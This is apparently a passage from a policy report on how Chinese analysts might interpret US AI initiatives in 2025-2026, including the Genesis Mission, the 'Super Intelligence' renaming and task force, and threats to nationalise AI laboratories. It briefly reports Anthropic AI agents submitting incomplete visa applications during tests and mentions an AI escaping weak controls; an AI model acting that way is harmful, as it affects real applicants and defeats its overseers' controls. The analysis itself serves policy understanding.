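The department showed the platform to the public at a summit in Washington in July 2026, before the August deadline. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, the demonstration came after several delays and was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. In the video, a researcher logs in once, chooses a commercial AI model and connects it to laboratory data and simulation tools. Outsiders could not tell from the recording how well the platform worked.

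At the same event the department announced awards to 278 teams from 342 institutions, totaling $250 million of the $293 million it had set aside. The largest award was $60 million for a three-year project on nuclear energy. Most of the others were first-phase awards of $500,000 to $750,000 each, according to Liu. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, a Manhattan Project site, is adding two computer systems called Discovery and Lux. A consortium of companies, universities and laboratories grew from about 40 members in July to about 70 in November.

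So far the department has reported mostly on participation and pledges, and it is too early to say whether American science has become more productive. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, urged the department to streamline its goals and messaging, and Congress to insist on clarity about concrete goals. If sympathetic Americans found the aims unclear, it is understandable that Chinese analysts disagreed about them.

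The mission's vocabulary became more alarming during the year, although its task hardly changed. Articles relaying the department's announcements in late 2026 describe its AI as "superintelligence" or "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* calls the companies' $2.5 billion of computing and model access "superintelligence tools and computing resources". It also describes the 2025 order as an effort "to harness superintelligence", though Trump had written only of AI. A Chinese analyst who read the later wording first could easily think that Washington had announced a superintelligence project in 2025.

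### How Chinese observers read it

The Chinese government seems to have said nothing official about the Genesis Mission when it began. Nobody raised it at the Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on November 25, 2025*, the day after Trump signed the order, or at the ministry's briefings on 26 and 27 November. Reporters asked mostly about Japan and Taiwan. In response to a question, the spokeswoman described a phone call between Trump and Xi the night before the first briefing as "positive, cordial and constructive".

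This silence doesn't prove that Beijing was relaxed. Officials may have studied the order privately, or may not have wanted to spoil a good phone call. But the ministry does comment on American AI. In March 2026 a Chinese broadcaster asked about reports that the Pentagon planned to use AI to look for weaknesses in China's power grids. The spokeswoman called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace, according to the ministry's *Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks Against China* (2026). People's Daily, CCTV and other state media could have asked about Genesis in November but asked about other subjects. They apparently cared more about a specific threat to Chinese power grids than about a grand comparison.

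Chinese state media treated the Manhattan Project comparison as a sign of American ambition before Genesis existed. The Global Times responded to the commission's earlier proposal with an article headlined *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024). Chinese specialists were divided when Trump adopted the comparison.

Li Yan directs technology and cybersecurity research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank that Western analysts generally link to China's state security ministry. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) described the order as clearly aimed at China but dismissed the Manhattan Project label as "little more than a political rallying point". He argued that AI, unlike the atomic bomb, is being developed in many places at once, and that no country can monopolise technology any more. He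 also doubted that Trump would sustain the funding or get agencies and companies to share their data.

Li wrote that Trump's order acknowledged that American science was lagging behind China's, but the order contains no such admission. His mistake shows that even a specialist with the published text available can find a rivalry in it that its author did not spell out.

Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026), analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, took the comparison much more seriously in *National Mobilization for the AI Era*. They judged the mission by its "policy intensity and organizational scale" and called it a nationwide mobilisation comparable to Apollo and the Manhattan Project. They expected it to strengthen the American research system and intensify technological competition, which is far less than a weapon that could defeat China's nuclear deterrent. They wrote before Congress refused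 the new office.

The harshest dismissal came from Zhang Zhipeng, whose South China Morning Post article *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* argued that the American state had gone from owning its technology to being a "mere tenant". In the 1940s Washington seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents, but now, he wrote, it was queuing to buy services from companies. He noted that Trump's order made the plans subject to available funds six times and concluded that nobody had guaranteed the money, which the 2026 budget fight has supported.

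Zhang's argument about ownership is weaker. In 2025 Amazon pledged to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing infrastructure for American government customers, and a government with access to that much computing could be dangerous even if it only rented it. Zhang is one opinion writer, and his article is not evidence that Beijing shares his view. The same caution applies to Li and the Fudan group, who may tell their government something different from what they publish in English.

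### A Chinese response

On 23 December 2025, a month after Trump's order, Chinese researchers launched an AI agent that can plan and run scientific research on the country's network of supercomputers. *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026), a South China Morning Post report reprinted in The Star, describes the launch in its headline as a move "to take on" the Genesis Mission.

The dates make it unlikely that China built its system in response to the Genesis Mission. The supercomputing network dates from 2023 and linked more than 30 centres by December 2025. Beijing had already called for AI to accelerate scientific discovery in August 2025, as part of AI Plus. The four weeks after Trump's announcement were probably too short to design and deploy such a system, and the Chinese scientists quoted at the launch did not mention the Genesis Mission. The reporter later describes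 Genesis as Washington's answer to AI Plus, so within the same article each country appears to be responding to the other. No Chinese programme is documented as having originated in the Genesis Mission. Both governments had their own reasons to use AI in science, but a reader who already believed in an arms race would take either account as confirmation.

### What a worried analyst could still point to

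The department that runs the mission also looks after America's nuclear weapons. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that seven of the original 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. Some are defensive, such as detecting a smuggled radioactive device or tracing its material. Others would use AI to search the records of old weapons tests, automate experiments on how warheads implode, and help designers get new warhead designs to the factories faster.

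None of this involves letting AI launch weapons, and Herbert Lin, a Stanford security scholar quoted in the article, sees AI as another step in the long history of using computers for weapons work. A rival might worry more about the department's seemingly harmless challenge of using AI to search satellite images and other data for signs of illicit nuclear material. Similar software might help find mobile missile launchers, and finding all of them is one route to a strategic monopoly. The department has not proposed this use, and launchers that move and hide are much harder to find.

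The mission also pools data and computing that used to be scattered across the government. As part of it, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for warheads, will develop classified AI, according to Jamison. Trump's order requires strict vetting of users and compliance with classification and export rules, and Gil's teams are planning for foreign espionage. But the laboratories hold weapons designs and companies' trade secrets, so they would need these precautions even if the government's description of the mission were accurate.

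Some of Gil's remarks could also suggest hostile intent. In April 2026 he told an audience in Washington that AI had the potential for "strategic surprise" and for doing things "beyond your ability to recover". He was warning that America must not fall behind and arguing for more money from Congress, but listeners in Beijing could take the same words as an American plan.

### Evidence that would tell the two apart

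An analyst would learn more from where the computing power goes than from any of these features. A science programme spreads it among many users, as the department has done with its 278 teams. A government seeking a monopoly would want most of it for a few very large training runs, and would probably take it from fusion and materials researchers. Gil has complained of a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity, which makes it unlikely that a crash programme is already under way.

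Models that predict how a plasma or an alloy behaves are unlikely to lead to superintelligence. Agents that design better AI systems would be much more worrying, especially if they began to improve their own successors. The mission's funding for chip design blurs this distinction somewhat, because better chips help every kind of AI.

The memorandums of December 2025 left companies free to serve other customers and to withdraw. Exclusive contracts, or orders to give the government priority over everyone else, would suggest something closer to the commission's plan, as would emergency spending of tens of billions of dollars a year.

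A steady flow of published results could reassure a rival. Trump's order requires a yearly report to the president on the platform's users, publications and prototypes, and Washington could release it. Hundreds of university teams would be difficult to recruit as cover for a secret weapons project, since many of their members want to publish and some would talk. If papers on one subject suddenly stopped, as the fission papers did in 1940, an analyst would have reason to investigate further.

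These tests can only show what the Genesis Mission is. The government gets its most capable general-purpose models from companies, so the research most relevant to superintelligence happens largely outside the mission. An analyst in Beijing who watched only the Department of Energy could correctly conclude that Genesis is a science programme and still miss an American bid for superintelligence elsewhere.

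## The Super Intelligence Force and American talk of AI dominance

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. The Force is a task force that writes recommendations, and "Super Intelligence" in its name means AI. Both facts were public, but a foreign analyst looking for a superintelligence project in Washington could easily miss them and mistake the Force for one, especially after nearly two years of hearing American leaders promise to dominate AI.

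### From "arms race" to no brakes

In the first week of his second term, Trump issued an executive order that made it official policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". The order was dated 23 January 2025. That May, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance in an interview whether the government would pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because of the "arms race" with China. He feared that if America paused and China did not, Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

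The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025 and also described a race for global dominance. Most of its recommendations to federal agencies were to loosen regulation, build data centres and power supplies faster, and export American AI to allies. A government seeking a monopoly would have little reason to spread its technology so widely, though it could sell older models abroad and keep a better one at home.

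Later orders used the same language for narrower purposes. In December 2025 Trump wrote that AI leadership would promote American "dominance across many domains", in an order meant mainly to stop individual states from regulating AI (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A June 2026 order referred to "our global AI dominance" while directing agencies to protect government computers from cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2026). The White House fact sheet on that order described the aim as keeping the United States "the global leader in AI innovation" (*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). These documents seem to use leadership and dominance interchangeably, but the two words would mean very different things to a rival.

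In September 2026 Trump was mostly arguing with Americans who wanted AI regulated or slowed down. On 19 September he called fears about AI a "hoax" on his social media platform, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Only High I.Q. individuals need apply!' Trump announces 'AI Force'* (2026), a reprint of a British radio station's report. He had already said the only guardrail the country needed was a smart president. Late in the month, CBS News and the Associated Press reported that he had promised never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

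These statements all come from one political strategy, so each adds little evidence to the others. The refusal to slow down is the most informative because it describes conduct that others can check. Beijing can infer from it that American companies will probably keep advancing, but not what the government would do with a decisive lead.

### AI becomes "Super Intelligence"

Trump proposed the new name to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, arguing that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He hoped other countries would adopt the name too, according to the Singaporean newspaper Zaobao's *中国外交部：尊重美方“超级智能”提法*. In the same speech, he repeated his opposition to regulating AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the name at the Security Council the next day.

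A week later Trump made the new name binding on the executive branch. His order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Existing regulations, contracts and grants can keep their wording, as can statutes, which only Congress can change.

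The reason was largely domestic. According to Hindustan Times, Trump wanted to improve the image of AI, which many Americans blame for high electricity prices and lost jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI, and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The order gives a grander reason for the new name, saying that the old one understates what the technology can do. It opens by saying that today's advanced systems increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". A reader who stopped there could think the American government was claiming to have built superintelligence, or to be close to building it.

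The definition two sections later rules this out. For now, it defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. CounselStack's *Definitions*, a copy of the statute, defines that broadly as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. Spam filters and software that suggests films probably qualify, so by this definition the United States has had "Super Intelligence" for decades.

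The definition may not last. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities praised in the opening. By late November there was no public sign that the adviser had done so. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most advanced systems, the name would change meaning again, and a foreign analyst would have to check the date of each American document to know what the name referred to.

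### Telling the two meanings apart

Six days before the order, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out that the term already had another meaning. In written English, only a space and two capital letters now distinguish "Super Intelligence", meaning ordinary AI, from "superintelligence", and even the trade press confuses them. In October, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) printed "Superintelligence" as one word in the title of an agreement about AI in general.

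Chinese media translate the new name as *chaoji zhineng*, which is also the title of the Chinese edition of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines that far outperform humans. Because Chinese has neither capitals nor spaces between words, a Chinese official reading a translated American document can tell only from context which meaning is intended.

The renaming makes official use of the word "superintelligence" much weaker evidence of an American bid for a strategic monopoly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a Chinese analyst puts the chance of such a bid at 10%. Before September 2026, the government might have named superintelligence as an official aim with probability 0.3 if it was making a bid and 0.03 if it was not. By Bayes' rule, seeing the word would have raised the analyst's estimate to about 53%. Under the order, agencies use the word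 in either case, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the estimate should stay at about 10%.

An analyst who did not know about the order, or a computer program that counts alarming words in American documents, would keep using the old probabilities. The estimate could then jump to 53% because of a description of a government website. The White House used the new name to describe America.gov, a portal that answers questions about public services and should eventually handle passport renewals.

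Many foreigners could make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real American superintelligence project as more branding, even if Washington announced it openly. Reassurance also becomes harder to word. Under the current definition, agencies already use "Super Intelligence" every day, so a promise not to build it would be absurd.

Some members of Congress use almost the same term for something they want to outlaw. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Its definition is closer to AGI than to the usual meaning of superintelligence, and it also covers any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A foreign reader could therefore find Washington promoting "Super Intelligence" and debating a ban on "Artificial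 Superintelligence" in the same year, without contradiction.

Company documents may become harder to interpret too. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The SEC could question companies that keep writing "AI" in their filings, but a binding rule would probably require a formal process and might violate the constitutional protection of free speech. If the SEC succeeded, an analyst could no longer learn much from finding the term in a company's annual report. Most news outlets have kept saying "AI", though, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes, so anyone who reads American news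 alongside the official documents should be able to work out what American officials mean.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, hours before signing the renaming order, Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders. That day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they are not legally enforceable.

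Attendees at the lunch described safety as part of winning. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for slower development earlier that month, said afterwards that by working together "we can win and we can win safely", according to DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. Clayton told reporters the group had agreed that American leadership in AI mattered most for national security.

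The Accord could still make a rival somewhat safer, because other countries also benefit if auditors find weak controls before an AI escapes them. But Beijing would not learn from an audit of a company's controls what the American government meant to do with a powerful model that worked as intended.

### The Force's mandate

Trump had first mentioned the Force in his 19 September post, calling it the "AI Force". He compared it to the Space Force, the branch of the armed forces he created in his first term, which made it sound military. But he said its purpose was to look for "BAD" in AI using the existing civil and criminal justice system, which is closer to police work.

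By 4 October the Force's purpose had grown to include coordinating federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Force would also protect Americans' interests and consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

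The White House has released little about how the Force works. Most of what is known about its charter comes from press reports summarised in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The charter directs the Force to examine the risks AI poses to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water supplies, and to study biological threats. It also proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their systems' safeguards.

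Clayton chairs the Force. His three deputies are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Vance and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

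The Force seems to have no power to command AI companies or build anything itself. It can recommend measures to Trump and coordinate agencies that have their own legal powers. The administration does not appear to have disclosed a budget for it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or just publicity.

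The Force's main task is to report to Trump within 120 days, which means around 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The report's subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation might do.

### The first two months

The Force first met in the week of 12 October. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), a report from a conservative news site, the Force adopted its charter and asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other dual-use applications; and the control and accountability of AI models. Clayton said the members had also set out a way to ensure that companies carried out the Accord.

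On 17 October Clayton told a television interviewer that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat". His main example was a failure at Anthropic, whose AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials had told the company to help those affected, patch their systems and keep it from happening again. He wanted a process for reporting such incidents quickly, and said the Force was considering whether to make reporting mandatory.

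On 5 November the Justice Department added a second body with a similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force, to protect American AI from foreign governments, international criminal groups and fraudsters. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in the announcement that the task force would support the department's partnership with Clayton. A rival could reasonably see this as preparation for a harder fight against Chinese spies. But it would be weak evidence of a race to superintelligence, since a government that only wanted to protect its companies' trade secrets would do the same.

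### Does the Force look like a bid?

Clayton's position is probably what would worry a rival most after the force's name. As director of national intelligence he oversees the American spy agencies, and he told the Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports that Michael leads Pentagon efforts to ensure American military technological superiority. An analyst could combine these facts with Trump's promise to lead the world in "Super Intelligence" to outline a case that the United States is bidding for it.

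These people's earlier careers weaken the case. Clayton had run the intelligence community for only two months when Trump chose him for the Force. He spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer, and as chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020 he oversaw more than 2,300 enforcement actions. He has pointed to risk management at the SEC and the Federal Reserve as a model for governing AI. General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, was an army engineer who had just overseen the construction of the Pentagon. A president who wanted to build a vast secret laboratory would probably look for someone more like Groves.

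Clayton's remark about being first is also ambiguous. He might have meant the first to build superintelligence, or the first to have each new generation of models. A leader who feared Chinese domination and had no wish to dominate China could say the same thing. So could a Chinese official, and under the spiral model each would see the other's statement as a threat.

Some of the reassuring evidence is weak too. A government planning a bid could easily invite religious groups to meetings for show. The practical evidence is stronger. Financial Express reports that the Force will not operate as an AI research laboratory, and nobody has publicly linked it to a training run, a supply of chips or a secure site for researchers. Its known work concerns accidents and misuse. It would also have been odd for Washington to draw attention to a secret bid by giving a publicity-seeking task force such a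 name.

None of this rules out a secret project elsewhere, and the Force could become more useful to one than it looks now. If laboratories had to report serious incidents to a body chaired by an intelligence chief, the government would learn a lot about the most capable AI systems, including how to control or use them. The same rules would make sense for a government worried only about accidents, so they would not show whether Washington intended to prevent accidents or to support a secret project.

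### Official responses from Beijing

Beijing had to respond to the new name almost immediately because it appeared in the American account of Xi Jinping's state visit in September. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and it used the new name for a planned dialogue on AI. *【ＡＩ】美國將「人工智能」改稱「超級智能」，中國外交部：尊重有關提法* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, notes that the Chinese account kept "artificial intelligence" throughout.

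On 26 September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson was asked about the name and said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of term, according to Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that the technology was still developing and that the parties could keep talking and look for consensus. In the original Chinese, which 赵 (2026) reported for CCTV in *美方用“超级智能”代替“人工智能”，外交部回应*, the spokesperson used only the term "artificial intelligence".

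The ministry avoided a quarrel and did not use the new name. It gave no sign of treating the name as a claim to superintelligence or a threat. But it was speaking just after a state visit that both governments wanted to present as a success, so its politeness is weak evidence of what Chinese officials thought in private. It also answered before Trump announced the Force under its final name. No official Chinese statement about the Force itself seems to have been reported in English.

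Beijing was much less polite in October, when Washington told civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies. The Commerce Ministry expressed strong dissatisfaction and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese firms, according to *Ministarstvo trgovine*, a report from the Montenegrin news site Mondo. The ministry also objected to American sanctions on Chinese companies accused of stealing trade secrets. These measures lost Chinese companies customers and damaged their reputations, while the new name did neither. The contrast suggests that Chinese officials, at least in public, pay more attention to what the United States does than to the words it uses.

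### Commentary in China, Russia and allied countries

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) presents the Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao as a critic of the renaming, but the arguments it reports are mostly about AI's economic value. Jiang writes that huge investment in AI has so far raised productivity mainly among software developers and data centre operators. He also cites Polanyi's paradox, the idea that people know how to do many things they cannot put into words, and argues that current models still handle mostly explicit and repetitive tasks.

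An official who accepted Jiang's view would see the new name as hype and have little reason to fear an imminent strategic monopoly. But Jiang does not speak for the government, and an official could share his doubts about the economy and still worry about AI in cyberwarfare.

Российская газета's *Чем известен Джей Клейтон, возглавивший Силы сверхинтеллекта в США* (2026), a profile of Clayton in the Russian government newspaper, translates the Force's name as *Sily sverkhintellekta*, or "Superintelligence Forces". Russians use *sily* for branches of the armed forces, and *sverkhintellekt* is the ordinary Russian word for superintelligence. The translation is reasonable, since Trump himself compared the Force to the Space Force. The article treats Clayton's appointment as an unexpected turn in a career that began on Wall Street, and shows no particular alarm.

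America's allies have said little publicly about how they interpret the Force or the talk of dominance. Trump asked every country at the United Nations to adopt his new name, but no allied government appears to have done so or to have publicly explained what it thinks the name means.

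## Government takeover of AI laboratories

The Super Intelligence Force cannot command an AI company, but other parts of the American government have threatened to. In 2026 the Pentagon warned Anthropic that it might force the company to drop limits on the military use of its AI. President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both said the public should own part of the industry. By late November the government had not taken over any AI laboratory. But it could gain much of an owner's control without buying shares, and a rival that watched only for a change of owner might not notice.

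Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, public contracts, control of computing power and security vetoes, and that in this sense it has already begun. This definition also covers European investment in AI data centres and a possible Indian government stake in the start-up Sarvam AI. A stake in Sarvam would not suggest that India intended to disarm its rivals, so an analyst needs to know what kind of control a government is taking, and over what.

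### Contracts and security rules

Governments most often influence AI laboratories by buying from them. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon and other agencies used its model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

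A rival can learn from such statements that the contracts exist, but not what the classified systems do. It can infer that the American armed forces want AI, as most armed forces do. It can learn little from the contracts about the speed of research, since the company still sells similar models to other customers.

Security rules are harder to interpret. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models. If the US government provided that help, Chinese intelligence would mainly notice that it was learning less, and could not tell whether the government had something new to hide.

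### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law, gives the president much stronger powers over private industry. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how these powers differ. The government can require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's, which it does routinely when it buys equipment and software. It can also compel a company to accept a contract and decide who gets scarce materials, services and facilities. It rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but has seldom used the power since.

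A rival would learn far more from an order allocating chips than from a priority order, which would show only that the Pentagon did not want to wait its turn. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a president might use the DPA to claim so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train an advanced model. The companies would keep their owners, but the result would be close to nationalisation. She adds that experts disagree about whether this could work in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

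Washington could hardly hide such an order. Cloud customers would lose access, companies would postpone products and chipmakers would redirect deliveries. A rival could infer that the government was in a hurry and wanted the computing power for one purpose, though not necessarily a hostile one. According to Rozenshtein, a company would probably obey under protest, because refusal carries criminal penalties, and immediately ask a judge to block the order. The rival might then learn the details from court papers.

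Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that the administration was spending Defense Production Act money on energy, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. That spending doesn't show that the law's compulsory powers were still in force, since Congress had last extended the law only through September.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

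The US government came closest to using the Defense Production Act's compulsory powers against an AI laboratory in February 2026. The Pentagon had agreed in its contract with Anthropic not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In January, however, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

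On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until Friday to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon might invoke the DPA or declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that would keep its products out of defence work. Experts told the Associated Press that using the DPA in this way would be unprecedented.

Rozenshtein thought the government's legal position depended on what it demanded. If it wanted Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that this was an existing product on new terms, and Anthropic could answer that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the DPA's broad wording slightly favoured the government on this point. If the government wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards, that would be more like demanding a new product, which the DPA does not clearly allow. Forced retraining might also violate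 the company's freedom of speech. But Rozenshtein added that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour.

Amodei refused on 26 February despite the threat, pointing out that one threat treated Anthropic as a security risk while the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the DPA to give officials "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The legal website Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat and chosen the supply chain label, with a six-month transition during which Anthropic would keep serving the military. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the label applied only to customers'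 use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

Courts have since disagreed about the supply chain risk label. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different rule, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude so that it would not do national security work.

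A Chinese analyst could take this dispute as some evidence that the US government was not assembling a crash programme. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of a model that already existed. It does not seem to have asked for Anthropic's chips or researchers, or told the company to stop selling to others, as a government starting such a programme might. When Anthropic refused unrestricted use, the Pentagon moved to stop using Claude, which would be an odd choice if it wanted to gather all the country's talent in one place.

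Hegseth was willing to threaten compulsion over contract terms, and a future secretary might do so over something larger. Around the same time, according to the discussion site SoylentNews, someone asked Katherine Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether its government contracts would oblige it to hand over an AGI. She answered, "No. We control which models we deploy." But a contract cannot protect a company against a valid order under the Defense Production Act, so a rival state would have reason to discount her answer.

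### Shares in AI companies

Sanders and Trump talked about ownership mainly as a way to share the profits. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* reports that in June 2026 Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of the big AI companies. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes the plan as a one-time tax, paid in shares to a public fund. The fund would have votes and board seats and pay dividends to citizens.

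Trump said the government would look into taking stakes in AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him describing a "partnership in this revolution". Officials had already held preliminary talks with AI companies, including with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about voluntarily giving up shares. In July Altman reportedly discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI and suggested that other leading companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*).

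By then the government already owned stakes in many private companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. The largest stake, about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, had grown in value from $10 billion to $50 billion by June, according to Dolan. In November 2026 Trump said he had also thought about taking a stake in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, but he worried about the legal problems.

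A rival can easily see such stakes, but they reveal little about a bid for superintelligence, because a shareholder profits when a company sells its models widely, while a state seeking a strategic monopoly would want to keep the best ones for itself. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, is more suspicious, calling the administration's stakes "bids for control, without an exit strategy". Sanders's fund would give the government much more control than a 5% holding. He wants it to help workers who lose out to AI, but a later president might use the fund's votes to put the laboratories at the Pentagon's disposal. A rival worried about opportunistic states would therefore have to consider later presidents as well as the one who set up the fund.

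### A merged project or full ownership

A merger of the laboratories under government direction would be much harder to explain as an investment. Aschenbrenner forecast something like this, whereas the commission that called for an AGI programme in 2024 proposed to fund companies through contracts. A rival would see competing companies' researchers moving to the same sites, computing clusters changing hands and fewer new products. It could infer that the laboratories now shared a goal and were probably working faster. It would also soon know less about the research, because people who used to publish or gossip would now hold security clearances.

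Full ownership would be the most conspicuous step. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were together worth nearly $4 trillion in June 2026, according to Daily Maverick, so buying out their shareholders would be very expensive and almost certainly require an act of Congress. Even such an expensive signal would leave the aims of the takeover unclear, because the government could run the laboratories as public utilities, order them to build weapons or shut them down.

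Some advocates of public ownership describe AI in ways that could frighten foreign readers. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Ackerman is criticizing the companies, but an official in Beijing might also question why the American state should control such a weapon.

Executives have treated nationalisation as possible but not imminent. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, warned that AI companies would provoke it if they took white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he didn't think this very likely. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes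 the idea, arguing that every major technological revolution produces similar calls for political control.

By late November 2026 the US government owned part of Intel and had stakes in rare-earth and quantum computing companies, but it had announced no stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other leading AI laboratory. There was also no public sign that it had merged laboratories, requisitioned their chips or used the Defense Production Act to compel them to work for the military.

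### Why a takeover could look like a bid

Pooled computing power would probably alarm a rival most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three American laboratories have 30 units of computing power each and three Chinese laboratories have 10 each. Each American laboratory then has three times as much as each Chinese one. If Washington merges its three, the merged project has nine times as much as any Chinese laboratory, and Beijing may fear that it is about to fall behind for good. If Beijing then merges its own, the ratio returns to three to one, so America has gained no lasting advantage. But the leading project in each country now has three times as much computing power as before, which has probably sped up both countries.

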